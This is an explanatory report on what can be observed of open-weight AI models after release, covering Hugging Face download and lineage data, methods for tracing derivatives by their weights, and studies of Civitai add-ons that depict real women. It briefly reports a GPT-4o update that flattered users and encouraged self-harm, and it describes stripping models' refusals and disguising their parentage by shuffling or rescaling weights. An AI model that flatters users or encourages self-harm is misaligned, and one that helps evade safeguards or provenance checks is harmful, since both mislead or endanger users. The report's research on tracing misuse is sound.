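# Tracking what released open models are actually used for

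## What can be seen of an open model after its release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question or the description of a picture, into an output. Someone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without an account, an internet connection or anything else from the company that trained it. Well-known examples include the language models Llama, from Meta, and R1, from DeepSeek, and the image generator Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" for most of them because their developers don't release the training data and code.

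Many commercial systems, by contrast, keep the weights on the provider's servers. Since every request passes through those servers, the provider can log it, screen it, ask who the customer is and close the account. The provider can also withdraw a model or restore an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI cannot do the same for its open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

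Once a model's weights are released, its developer cannot watch deployments, notice patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "loss of visibility". The admission is somewhat more credible because staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Withdrawing the model does not restore visibility. A website can delete its copy, which deters many casual users, but copies that people have already downloaded still work.

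The developer of an open model has, by default, no record of how it is used, and even the provider of a hosted model has only a partial one. The provider sees users' requests but much less of their purposes or consequences. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST, notes that even Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations with its hosted models, cannot settle what a user intended. When another firm builds a product on a hosted model, the model's developer may not learn what the product is for unless that firm tells them.

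### Copies, changes and family records

Outsiders are mostly limited to studying how the models themselves are shared. Much of this sharing happens on model hubs, sites where people upload and download models. Hugging Face is the large general hub, and Civitai specialises in image generation.

A derivative is any published model that someone has made from another. The most common way to make one is fine-tuning, which means training a released model further on new examples. A firm might fine-tune a general language model (the base model) on contracts until it drafts them well. People also merge two models by combining their weights.

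Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, while a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small correction. Most of a model consists of large grids of numbers, or matrices. If one of these, W, has d rows and d columns, the LoRA supplies two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and the software computes with W + BA instead of W. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the LoRA about 65,000, less than half of one percent as many. A LoRA is therefore a small file that takes little compute to train, but it works only with a base model that it fits. A typical one makes an image generator draw the same cartoon character every time.

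A quantized copy stores the same weights at lower numerical precision so that they fit on a machine with less memory. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that loading Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory at its original 16 bits per parameter and 405 at 8 bits. That is still far more than a laptop has, but the same halving determines whether an ordinary computer can run a model fifty times smaller.

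Lineage is the record of which model came from which. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a model's parent in a field of its description. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site then classifies the relation as adapter (which includes LoRAs), finetune, merge or quantized. The documentation gives the example of a merge that lists two parents, InfinityRP-v1-7B and mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4. The record depends on what uploaders choose to enter, so someone can hide a model's parentage by leaving the field blank.

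### One image model, from release to harm

Suppose a company trains an image generator and uploads the weights to a hub. At that point, the company knows more about the model than anyone else does, but it can see little of how people use it. The hub can count downloads. The company can also "gate" the model, so that people must log in and request access before downloading it, and some companies ask for contact details too. Gating gives the company a list of people who downloaded the model, but the list does not show what they did with it. It also leaves out anyone who got a copy from another person or a mirror site.

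A hobbyist might gather a couple of dozen photographs of an actress and train a LoRA that makes the model draw her. While the file stays on his disk, nobody else knows it exists. If he uploads it to a hub, the public can see an account name, a date, a description, sample pictures and probably the base model. Researchers can study these uploads more easily than any other stage of a model's use, but they will find only people who wanted an audience.

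Other people then make the model easier to use. One person uploads a quantized copy that runs on an older graphics card. Another builds a website where customers pay to turn a photograph of someone into a nude picture of that person. Solaiman and colleagues mention applications of this sort, built on image models and used by and against minors, as a source of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of an identifiable person who did not agree to them. Because the website is a hosted service, its operator may well have logs, but has strong reasons to keep them private. Outsiders can see the site's advertisements, perhaps its visitor numbers, and its code if the operator published it. They often can't tell which model the site uses, because an interface can hide it.

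The next stage, private use, is mostly invisible to outsiders. When a man uses the base model and the LoRA on his own computer to turn a description into a picture, no request leaves the machine, so the developer, the hub and the maker of the LoRA learn nothing. The only record is on his disk, where the police might find it if they had cause to look. If he rented a computer in a data centre instead, the rental company would at least have his account and billing records.

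If he posts the picture on a forum, he leaves a trace again. Other users see it, the forum's operator has the server's records, and a researcher can save the image and the conversation around it. The file may still contain metadata that names the model or the settings, or a watermark, which is a faint pattern that identifies the picture as AI-generated. Someone running the software himself can switch both off, though, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people can also forge them. The conversation is often better evidence, because it may include a request for pictures of a certain woman or a reply that links to a LoRA. If he sends the picture in a private message, as a blackmailer would, it leaves no public trace.

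The person harmed is the actress, or a schoolgirl whose classmate used the website. She may report the image to the platform, a hotline or the police, but she may also tell nobody or never find out about it. Any report describes the image and the victim, and there is usually no reason for it to name the model, let alone the version.

Researchers have tried to find ways to trace a modified model back to the one it came from. Some methods embed a watermark in the weights, while others compare two models' weights to infer whether one descends from the other. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, likens these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics because they are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning, merging and quantizing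 can each make existing watermarks undetectable. They add that mapping a whole hub by comparing weights would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and that the comparison methods do not yet handle merged models. They also read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models and a handful of image and video generators and found no mention of such techniques, though developers may do more than they report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation as still needed.

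Comparing weights requires access to them. The hub supplies them for public derivatives, but a picture posted on a forum doesn't come with the weights of the model that generated it.

### Can, adapted, used, harmed

Discussions of open models tend to run together four claims that need separate evidence:

1. The model can do a harmful thing.
2. Someone has adapted it to do that thing.
3. Someone has used it that way.
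4. Someone has suffered harm as a result.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more, even at reduced precision, so most people could use the model only if someone else ran it for them. An uploaded LoRA of an actress establishes the second claim and makes the third very likely, but it doesn't show whether people made five pictures with it or fifty thousand. A fraudster can use a language model to write a thousand phishing messages and have a spam filter catch them all.

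The claims do not have to come true in order. Plenty of misuse needs no adaptation, because the base model already complies or because a cleverly worded request gets past its refusals. The gap between use and harm also varies. In many countries, making an image of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is already an offence, so use and harm nearly coincide. With biological weapons, years of laboratory work could separate a model's answer from any casualty.

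Adaptation also matters because a few skilled people can do it for many others. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model by skill, from ordinary users who never work with the weights to organisations with resources like the developer's own, and they stress how more skilled groups help less skilled ones. Once a competent team has removed a model's refusals and published the resulting uncensored model, anyone can download it.

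Developers mostly gather evidence on the first claim. Their pre-release capability evaluations test which harmful tasks a model could perform or help with. A more demanding kind partly bears on the second claim: the testers fine-tune the model themselves to strip its safeguards and then measure what it can do. Both Casper and colleagues and the AI Security Institute regard this as necessary for open releases, and it is clearly the better test, since an attacker would do the same. It shows that the adaptation is feasible and roughly what it costs, but not whether anyone outside the laboratory will bother to do it. Rao and colleagues make the general point that controlled tests leave out the dynamics of real use.

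Ecosystem signals are the public traces of a model's spread or use after release, and they vary in how strongly they show actual use. A download shows little more than that someone has the model. A derivative is direct evidence that someone adapted it. Forum posts can be direct evidence of use. Application code is weaker evidence, because it shows only that somebody built a tool, which may never have been run. Advertisements on criminal markets are weaker still, because the sellers are criminals and may be lying. Reports from victims, hotlines and courts are evidence of harm itself, so they are better treated as the outcome to predict than as another signal.

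The outcome to predict is realized misuse, which is harmful use that has occurred, as distinct from use that is possible or that someone advertises. Do tests before release or signals after release predict it better, for which harms, and how early? This is a question about predictive validity, the degree to which a measurement agrees with an outcome that someone observes later and independently.

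Suppose a researcher counts LoRAs of real women on a hub and then checks the count against the number of fake nudes on a forum whose members share links to that hub. The two figures will probably agree, partly because both come from the same community of people who post publicly. Participants in the NIST workshops behind the study by Rao and colleagues raised the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data happen to be available. Signals from hubs and forums are very prone to it. People who use models at home and post nothing appear in neither count, so we would learn little about them even from a strong correlation.

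The tests and the public traces also tend to concern different harms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, large developers' safety frameworks focus their testing on a few dangers, such as biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and give less emphasis to non-consensual intimate imagery. Public traces are plentiful for sexual images and for uncensored models. One would hope to find none for biological weapons, but their absence would prove very little. Few harms have both a test and a public trace, which a fair comparison requires.

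In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor the risks of open models and not restrict them for the time being, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. This policy assumes that signs of trouble will appear in public, and soon enough for someone to act on them. Unlike a test before release, these signs come too late to stop the weights from getting out. At most, they can lead a hub to remove a derivative, the police to open an investigation, or a developer to reconsider its next model.

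## Downloads and family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face held more than three million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders can use programs to request the hub's records through its API. For each model, the API returns the account name, upload date, task label (such as "text-generation"), licence, numbers of likes and downloads, and the parent model if the uploader named one. Most of what researchers know about the spread of open models comes from the parent and download fields.

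Uploaders fill in the parent field themselves and can override the hub's classification of how a model relates to its parent. Hugging Face documents four such relations, but the dataset published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), which collects the hub's metadata up to March 2025, contains eleven values for the relation.

### How the hub counts a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the server counts downloads by counting requests for certain "query files". For many models, this is config.json, a small settings file. If the server counted every file request, one person's download of a large language model split into thirty files would count as thirty downloads.

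Replies on Hugging Face's forum describe how download counts can be too high or too low. One in the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* notes that the count includes both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only information about it. Software that already has a model on disk often sends a HEAD request at startup to check that its copy is current, and this can count as a download even though no model is downloaded. A reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains that a program that fetches only the weights and skips the query file isn't counted. For GGUF, a file format popular for running quantized copies on ordinary computers, the hub counts the weight files themselves, so someone who copies a whole repository containing ten versions may be counted several times.

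The first thread began because the all-time totals of several public models were falling from one day to the next, which a true running total can't do. The suggestion in the reply to treat the drops as revisions of the counter is sensible, but nobody outside the company can tell what it revised.

Even a correct download count would not show how many people use a model. A software project that tests its code 300 times a day, each time on a fresh machine that fetches the same small model, would generate about 110,000 downloads a year without anyone reading the output. A hospital that downloads a model once and runs it for 2,000 staff would generate one download, as would the operator of a website that turns photographs into nude pictures, however many customers the site has. A copy obtained from another hub or from a friend adds nothing to the count, and a copy downloaded from a re-upload on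 Hugging Face counts toward the re-upload instead of the original repository.

### Five years of download logs

The best attempt to clean up these numbers is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models, which together had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

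In the Model Atlas dataset, the highest all-time public download count for a single model is 2.17 billion, about as many downloads as Longpre and colleagues found for 851,000 models over five years. The public counters mostly measure automated downloads, so they are a poor way to estimate how many people have a model.

Longpre and colleagues found that even when they counted only one download per user per day, models from before 2023 drew a disproportionate share of downloads, largely because outdated software still loads them. For example, automated tests for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloaded OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone used. They therefore added a second filter, which counts a download only if it comes within a year of the model's creation.

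Filtering by creation date works well except when somebody re-uploads an old model, because the copy gets a new date and counts as a new model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022, yet a repository of that name ranks second by downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.4% of the total. Another repository, stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive, adds 1.1%, and one called yolo-world-mirror is third on the all-time list.

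Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit a derivative's downloads to its uploader and sometimes to the base model. When they credit uploaders, the largest account for models created in that last year is lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen with 4.6%. LM Studio is an application for running models at home, and the account supplies copies of models converted for it. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of such intermediaries, who quantize, fine-tune and repackage the large developers' models. Someone tracking misuse can't see which variant people chose if downloads are credited to the base model, or how much people depend on a handful of developers if downloads are credited to the uploader.

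The study's main subject is economic concentration. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of cumulative downloads. After the release of Stable Diffusion, image generators of its type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% within a year, and many of the new uploaders were hobbyists. With the one-year filter applied, unaffiliated accounts have 38.7% of all-time downloads, more than the organisations of any single country.

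The 200-download threshold makes sense for a study of market power because it excludes only 2.4% of downloads, but it also excludes about a million models. A LoRA that generates images of one particular schoolgirl might have thirty downloads, so a study with this threshold would leave it out.

### Hugging Face's own reports in 2026

Hugging Face published reports on its platform in March, August and November 2026. The March report (Hugging Face, 2026) almost certainly overstates how concentrated downloads are when it attributes 49.6% of them to the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models account for that share, having counted every model that was in the top 200 in any of 265 weeks. Someone seems to have misread "the top 200 of each week" as "the top 200".

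The August report, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, describes an even steeper concentration. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short news summary of the report, 1.5% of the 2.96 million repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,000 models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives the same figures in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

Both accounts also relay that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. That share leaves about 426,000 models with 200 or more, but Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 a year earlier, when the hub was smaller. Their stricter counting should, if anything, have produced a lower number. Hugging Face may have revised its counters or removed models, or the two teams may have defined lifetime downloads differently. Until someone explains the gap, neither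 share is safe to quote as fact.

The most downloaded models are mostly small and unremarkable. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion account for 1%. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, probably made by software rather than by people directly. It turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare their meanings, and it cannot write a phishing message or generate an image of a person. Only one repository appears in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. Concerns about misuse of open models therefore apply to a small share of downloads, and we can learn almost nothing about that misuse from a rise or fall in the total.

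The AI Wire adds that thirteen of the top 25 models by downloads "date from 2022". Some are probably older. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) points out that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every earlier model that date.

Derivatives are better evidence of what people do with large models, because somebody had to make each one. The August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times the number for Meta's models, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. It estimates that Qwen gains 180 to 210 new repositories a day. The spring report counted a little over 113,000 Qwen derivatives. Growing from there to the August count would take six or seven months at that pace, so the spring figure probably dates from January. The November figure of more than 170,000, relayed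 by 凤凰网, fits the same pace.

Other counts of Qwen derivatives vary widely. The spring report counts more than 200,000 by including every model with a Qwen tag, and Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there are more than 300,000, though it may be including other hubs. Hugging Face's own count is also ambiguous. Its third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models, including Qwen, in forms that are easier to fine-tune. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of Qwen, the new model is counted under Unsloth when derivatives are counted by immediate parent.

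Many derivatives involve little adaptation. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published 54. If the total of 151,448 includes them, nearly a fifth of Qwen's derivatives are the same models in a different file format. The conversions show that people want to run Qwen on their own computers, but not that anyone has changed what the model does.

Uploads also don't always reflect a person's decision anymore. 凤凰网 reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026. Researchers who treat a burst of derivatives as a sign of human interest will be wrong increasingly often.

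### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues assembled family trees from the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. The API returns lists of at most 1,000 models, so they paged through the lists to collect metadata, then separately requested each model card, the page where an uploader describes a model.

One family tree on Hugging Face starts from granite-3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members, counting granite-3.1 itself. Eighteen are its direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantized copies. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tunes, and the tree goes down five generations. IBM would miss those 128 models if it looked only at direct children.

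The study borrows terms from genetics, which need some care because it measures how similar two models are by comparing the words in their metadata, not their weights. It represents each model as a list of word frequencies, with rare words counting more, and takes the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Related models score higher than random pairs. Two fine-tunes of one parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which suggests that the changes run in a common direction. But two people who upload with the same tool may get similar metadata for models that behave quite differently.

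The direction of the changes is the most useful result, particularly for licences. Laufer and colleagues treated every case in which a child model's licence differs from its parent's as a step from one licence to another, then looked for the ordering of licences that best fits all the steps. If ninety models went from licence X to licence Y and ten went from Y to X, for example, X belongs upstream of Y. The steps overwhelmingly run in one direction. Licences tend to change from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones and to "copyleft", which requires anyone who passes on a modified version to keep the same open terms. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for instance, is upstream of Apache 2.0.

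Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbids certain uses and requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass the terms on. Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what a model is used for. When an uploader fine-tunes Llama 3 and labels the result "apache-2.0", the label no longer reflects Meta's bans, such as the one on sexual exploitation. The bans probably still apply in law, since the uploader can't give away rights that Meta withheld, but the next person to download the file has no reason to know that. Permissive licences, most commonly Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up more than 60% of the licences that uploaders report.

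Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply with licences. Carelessness would produce much the same pattern, because an uploader who doesn't think about licences is likely to pick the most familiar one. The legal question matters little for misuse, because terms of use won't deter someone who wants to make fake nudes of a colleague. The practical loss is that a hub or developer who wants a derivative taken down for breaching its terms must first establish where it came from.

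About 67% of the models have a model card. The median card has 238 words, and the longest has about 2.8 million. Cards get shorter further down a lineage and contain more template and machine-generated text, so the models furthest from their original developer tend to have the least documentation, even though outsiders would most like to read about them.

### Finding a parent from the weights

When the parent field is blank or wrong, it may still be possible to identify the parent from the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's.

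Imagine three models with four weights each:

| Model | Weights |
|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 2.00, −1.00, 0.50 |
| B | 1.03, 2.00, −0.96, 0.50 |
| C | 1.03, 1.88, −0.96, 0.45 |

The distance between two models is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The weights of A and B differ by 0.03, 0, 0.04 and 0, so the distance between them is 0.05. The distance is 0.13 from B to C and about 0.14 from A to C. An unrelated model would typically be much further from all three. The two shortest links are A–B and B–C, which puts B in the middle.

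One can also use the distances to check whether someone made B and C separately from A. In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated rounds of fine-tuning change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so the squared distances add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. If A were the parent of both, the squared distance from B to C should be about 0.05² + 0.14², or 0.022, but it is 0.017. If C was instead made from B, the squared distance from A to C should be about 0.05² + 0.13², which gives a distance that rounds to 0.14, the same as in the example. I chose the example's numbers to fit this second case.

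Distance is the same in both directions, however, so these figures fit A → B → C, C → B → A, or B as the parent of the other two. Upload dates help, but they mislead when an early model is re-uploaded late. Laufer and colleagues cite work which found that models higher up a family tree tend to have larger weights overall. In the example, the square root of the summed squares of the weights is 2.50 for A, slightly less for B and 2.39 for C, which favours A as the ancestor, although individual cases can go against this tendency.

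The differences can also show how someone made a derivative. If an uploader merges a rank-8 LoRA into a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the new matrix minus the old one has rank 8 at most. The difference between matrices from two unrelated models would almost never have such a low rank.

Checking a stated parent takes one comparison, but finding all the unstated ones could mean comparing every pair of models. Among n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about two trillion for two million models and 4.5 trillion for three million. At one second per pair, a single computer would need about 63,000 years to compare two million models.

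Researchers don't need to compare every pair of models. They can first group models by the shapes of their matrices and compare only within each group. Reading 10,000 weights from fixed positions in each model, at two bytes each, would produce about 40 gigabytes for two million models, which fits on a laptop. Researchers can also compare each model only with its likely ancestors. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 main language models, and matching two million uploads against those takes three billion comparisons. This last shortcut finds the original model in a family but not the intermediate model at which someone removed the refusals.

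### Testing for a common origin

A small distance between two models suggests that one was derived from the other, but a firm accused of relabelling another firm's model can dispute how small the distance must be. A statistical test can set that threshold. It starts from the assumption that the two models are independent, meaning that their developers trained them from separate random starting weights.

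The test relies on the arbitrary order of hidden units in a neural network. Each layer contains thousands of these units, each of which computes a number from the layer's input and passes it on. Swapping units 17 and 18, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, doesn't change the model's outputs. If two models were trained independently, unit 17 in one therefore has no special connection with unit 17 in the other, even if both developers used the same training text. In a fine-tuned copy, however, unit 17 still resembles unit 17 of the parent.

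The tester measures how well the two models' units match in their published order, then measures again after each of 999 random shuffles of one model's units. If the published order matches better than every shuffle, the chance of that result for independent models is one in a thousand. The tester needs both sets of weights and compatible layers, but no information about the training data.

This test shows that two models share an origin, but not which one was copied from the other. It also assumes that nobody has changed the order of the units. Someone who wants to hide a model's parentage can shuffle the units before uploading it, which makes their order random without changing how the model works. The tester can respond by pairing units that react alike to the same inputs, but independently trained models also have some such units, so the simple one-in-a-thousand reasoning no longer applies.

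Rescaling the weights is another easy way to disguise a model's origin. Suppose that one weight of 1.0 feeds a unit, a second weight of 0.6 multiplies its output, and the unit does nothing else to the signal. Changing the weights to 2.0 and 0.3 leaves the product at 0.6. The distance between the two versions is about 1.04, twenty times the distance between A and B above, even though the two models behave identically. A tester who suspects rescaling can first rescale both models to a common standard. The tester probably has the advantage when the uploader puts little effort into the disguise, and most uploaders who leave the parent field blank probably do so out of laziness.

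### Merges, distillation and watermarks

Merging makes a model's parents hard to identify even when nobody is hiding them. The average of A and C is 0.07 from both, but it is also 0.07 from B, which contributed nothing to it. A method that looks for the nearest relative has no basis for choosing among the three. If the tester already suspects A and C, the merge is easy to confirm because it lies exactly halfway between them. Otherwise, the tester faces two trillion possible pairs of parents for each merged model on a hub of two million. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their similarity analysis so that every model would have at most one parent.

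In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If the new model starts from its own random weights, an independence test will correctly classify the two as independent, even though one learned its behaviour from the other. A distilled model can also descend from two models in different ways. In 2025, DeepSeek published several models that it made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of R1. Their weights come from Qwen or Llama and much of their behaviour comes from R1, but a family tree that allows only one parent per model can't show both.

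A developer can plant a mark in a model before release instead of relying on inherited traits. The developer can shift a secret selection of weights by tiny amounts and look for those shifts later. The developer can also train the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, which makes it possible to test a suspicious website without seeing the weights of the model it runs.

Casper and colleagues warn that ordinary modifications can make such marks undetectable. Averaging a marked model with an unmarked sibling halves every shift the mark made to the weights. If the shift is 0.001 and quantization rounds weights to steps of 0.01, about nine in ten marked weights round to the value they would have had without the mark, and the detector has to find a faint statistical excess among the rest. Fine-tuning changes the weights further, and it can overwrite the reply to a secret phrase because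 the new training examples don't reward the model for keeping it. A mark that survives light fine-tuning may not survive heavy fine-tuning, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a model wasn't derived from the marked one.

### Little about purpose

A researcher who knew what every model was derived from would still know little about what people want it for. The task label "text-generation" covers both a homework tutor and a tool for writing scam emails. Repository names may not help either, since three of the ten most downloaded repositories of all time in Longpre and colleagues' list are called fav_models, misc and dependencies.

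Even a descriptive name can fail to show what people use a model for. The most downloaded model in the snapshot by Laufer and colleagues is Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection, which recognises explicit pictures. They suppose that people use it for content moderation, which is the most likely explanation. But a pornography site could use the same model to sort its images, and the download record would look the same.

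Uploaders who want an audience reveal more about what their models are for, by putting "uncensored" in the name, or the name of the actress whose face a LoRA reproduces. The model with the most recorded children in that snapshot is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. Its family tree shows how many add-ons it has, but finding out whom they depict requires reading the titles and looking at the sample pictures.

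## Image add-ons that depict real people on Civitai and Hugging Face

In early 2025, about 15% of the add-on files on Civitai were made for generating images of one particular real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 such files, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 33,804, using records collected at about the same time. Civitai banned likenesses of real people in May 2025, so nobody can repeat these counts on the live site. The two studies are therefore among the best records of what people uploaded to a large hub while it allowed such files.

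### Two labels and a keyword search

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's API to collect every file that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024, along with its other tags, description, upload date and download count. After an initial look, they judged that nearly all these files were for making photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, so they treated the tag as sufficient evidence of that. Most of the files are named after the person, as in "Taylor Swift LORA". Four in five of the files were LoRAs, and together the files had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since Civitai launched in November 2022. Hawkins and colleagues call them all "deepfake models", whether or not anything about them is sexual.

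Wagner and Cetinic used a different field in the records, a yes-or-no flag for a "person of interest", which marked 33,804 of 221,304 add-ons. The two totals are within 2% of each other, which suggests that neither label is badly off, though both could miss files whose uploaders concealed the subject. Wagner and Cetinic found many names with digits in place of similar-looking letters, apparently to get past moderation.

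Using a third method, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hubs, including Civitai and Hugging Face, up to May 2026 and found far fewer files, only 935, advertised for likenesses of real people. Civitai's ban must explain part of the difference, but so does the search method. The team took about ten search words for each kind of forbidden content from the hubs' own rules, entered them in the hubs' search engines and had GPT-5 classify the results from their descriptions and sample pictures. This search would probably miss a LoRA titled only with an actress's name. But the team also counted every version of a file and every copy on another hub separately, which raises the total. The count of 935 is 97% lower than 34,439, but we can't tell from these two figures how much of that fall really happened.

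### A closer look at 15,349 models

Hawkins and colleagues also examined both hubs to find out which base models people were adapting. They searched for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, which are terms for two of the most popular families of open image generators. They dropped models with fewer than 10 downloads a month on Hugging Face or 250 in total on Civitai, as well as the developers' own base models and quantized copies. On Civitai they kept only LoRAs. This left 15,349 models.

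The researchers labelled each add-on by hand from its name and description. If a title contained a name, they searched Google to see whether it belonged to an identifiable person. A file named after a character also counted if it reproduced the actor's face, so "Walter White" would count as Bryan Cranston. They checked the sample pictures for these character files and excluded any file whose samples were all cartoons. They inferred each person's gender from the name. They never ran the models, because they did not want to create such images themselves.

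| Base model family | Depict a real person, Hugging Face | Depict a real person, Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Of these roughly 2,080 models, 96% depict women. People often apply that percentage to the whole set of almost 35,000, as *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) does. It is probably about right there too, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" files depict women. Labelling mistakes are also unlikely to change the percentage much, because more than 130 of the models labelled as depicting women would have to depict men for the share to drop to 90%, and a film star's gender is easy to look up.

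The other percentages are less certain. The team wrote its labelling rules after a pilot, but it does not report how often two people labelling the same model agreed. It also kept 716 possible duplicates that it found across the two hubs so it could study each hub separately.

I think the selection by name is a bigger problem than either of these. A file titled "Taylor Swift LORA" would not be in the sample, because its title contains none of the search terms. When Flux appeared in August 2024, uploaders had a good reason to put its name in their titles, because Stable Diffusion add-ons don't work with it. People uploading another Stable Diffusion add-on had less reason to name the base model. The gap between 11% and 35% may therefore partly reflect how people title their files.

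Hawkins and colleagues found that 44.3% of the Flux LoRAs they sampled from December 2024 on Civitai depicted a real person. They submitted the paper on 22 January 2025, so a December file had only weeks to reach the 250 downloads needed to enter the sample. This short window favours the most popular subjects.

Hugging Face already forbade content published without the consent of the people in it. The team found nearly 200 such files there, and none of the model cards they examined mentioned consent. At the time, Civitai forbade sexual images of real people on its site, but its rules did not clearly forbid files that could be used to make them.

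### Stated purpose and actual use

That rule gave uploaders good reason to leave sex out of their descriptions, but many mentioned it anyway. Among the "Celebrity" files, 14.5% also had the tag "sexy" and nearly 9% had "pornstar", though only 77 files had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" (not safe for work). Hawkins and colleagues treat such words as warning signs. "Sexy" is a weak one, because people also choose popular tags to get noticed, and Wagner and Cetinic found it on 21% of all Civitai models tagged "woman". Celebrity files had it less often, perhaps because uploaders were being careful. Some descriptions are stronger evidence, such as one in which the uploader explained that training on explicit pictures had made the file tend to produce explicit results.

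About 257 of the 15,349 models in the sample counted as both sexual and depicting a real person. This figure mostly reflects who is depicted, because the rules classified any model of a pornographic performer as sexual.

A LoRA file can contain evidence that its page omits, because training software often records in the file how many times each caption word occurred in the training set. Wagner and Cetinic looked for these records in the 40,000 most downloaded files on Civitai. Of the files with readable captions, about half included at least one word that Danbooru, an anime picture site, groups under sex. But a caption word is poor evidence that a picture was explicit, because the captions mostly come from automatic taggers, many of which use vocabulary learned from Danbooru. In one file, for an anime character in a kimono, the tagger had applied "breasts" to 62 of 108 pictures.

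A file with no sexual content at all can still help someone make NCII. Software can add the corrections BA from two LoRAs to the same weight matrix W:

W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Here s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each add-on. The first might be trained on red-carpet photographs of an actress, and the second on explicit pictures of no particular person. Gorwa and Veale, in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), pointed out that Civitai made such combinations easy even though its rules forbade the resulting images. A hub with 100 face add-ons and 50 explicit add-ons that fit the same base model offers 5,000 combinations, and a moderator who reads all 150 add-on pages may find no mention of any of these combinations.

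The second add-on often isn't needed. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai with the single words "woman" and "man", using identical settings. The women came out mostly nude, while the men were often in professional clothes. This small experiment suggests that someone who combines an ordinary face file with one of these models could get a nude picture without asking for one.

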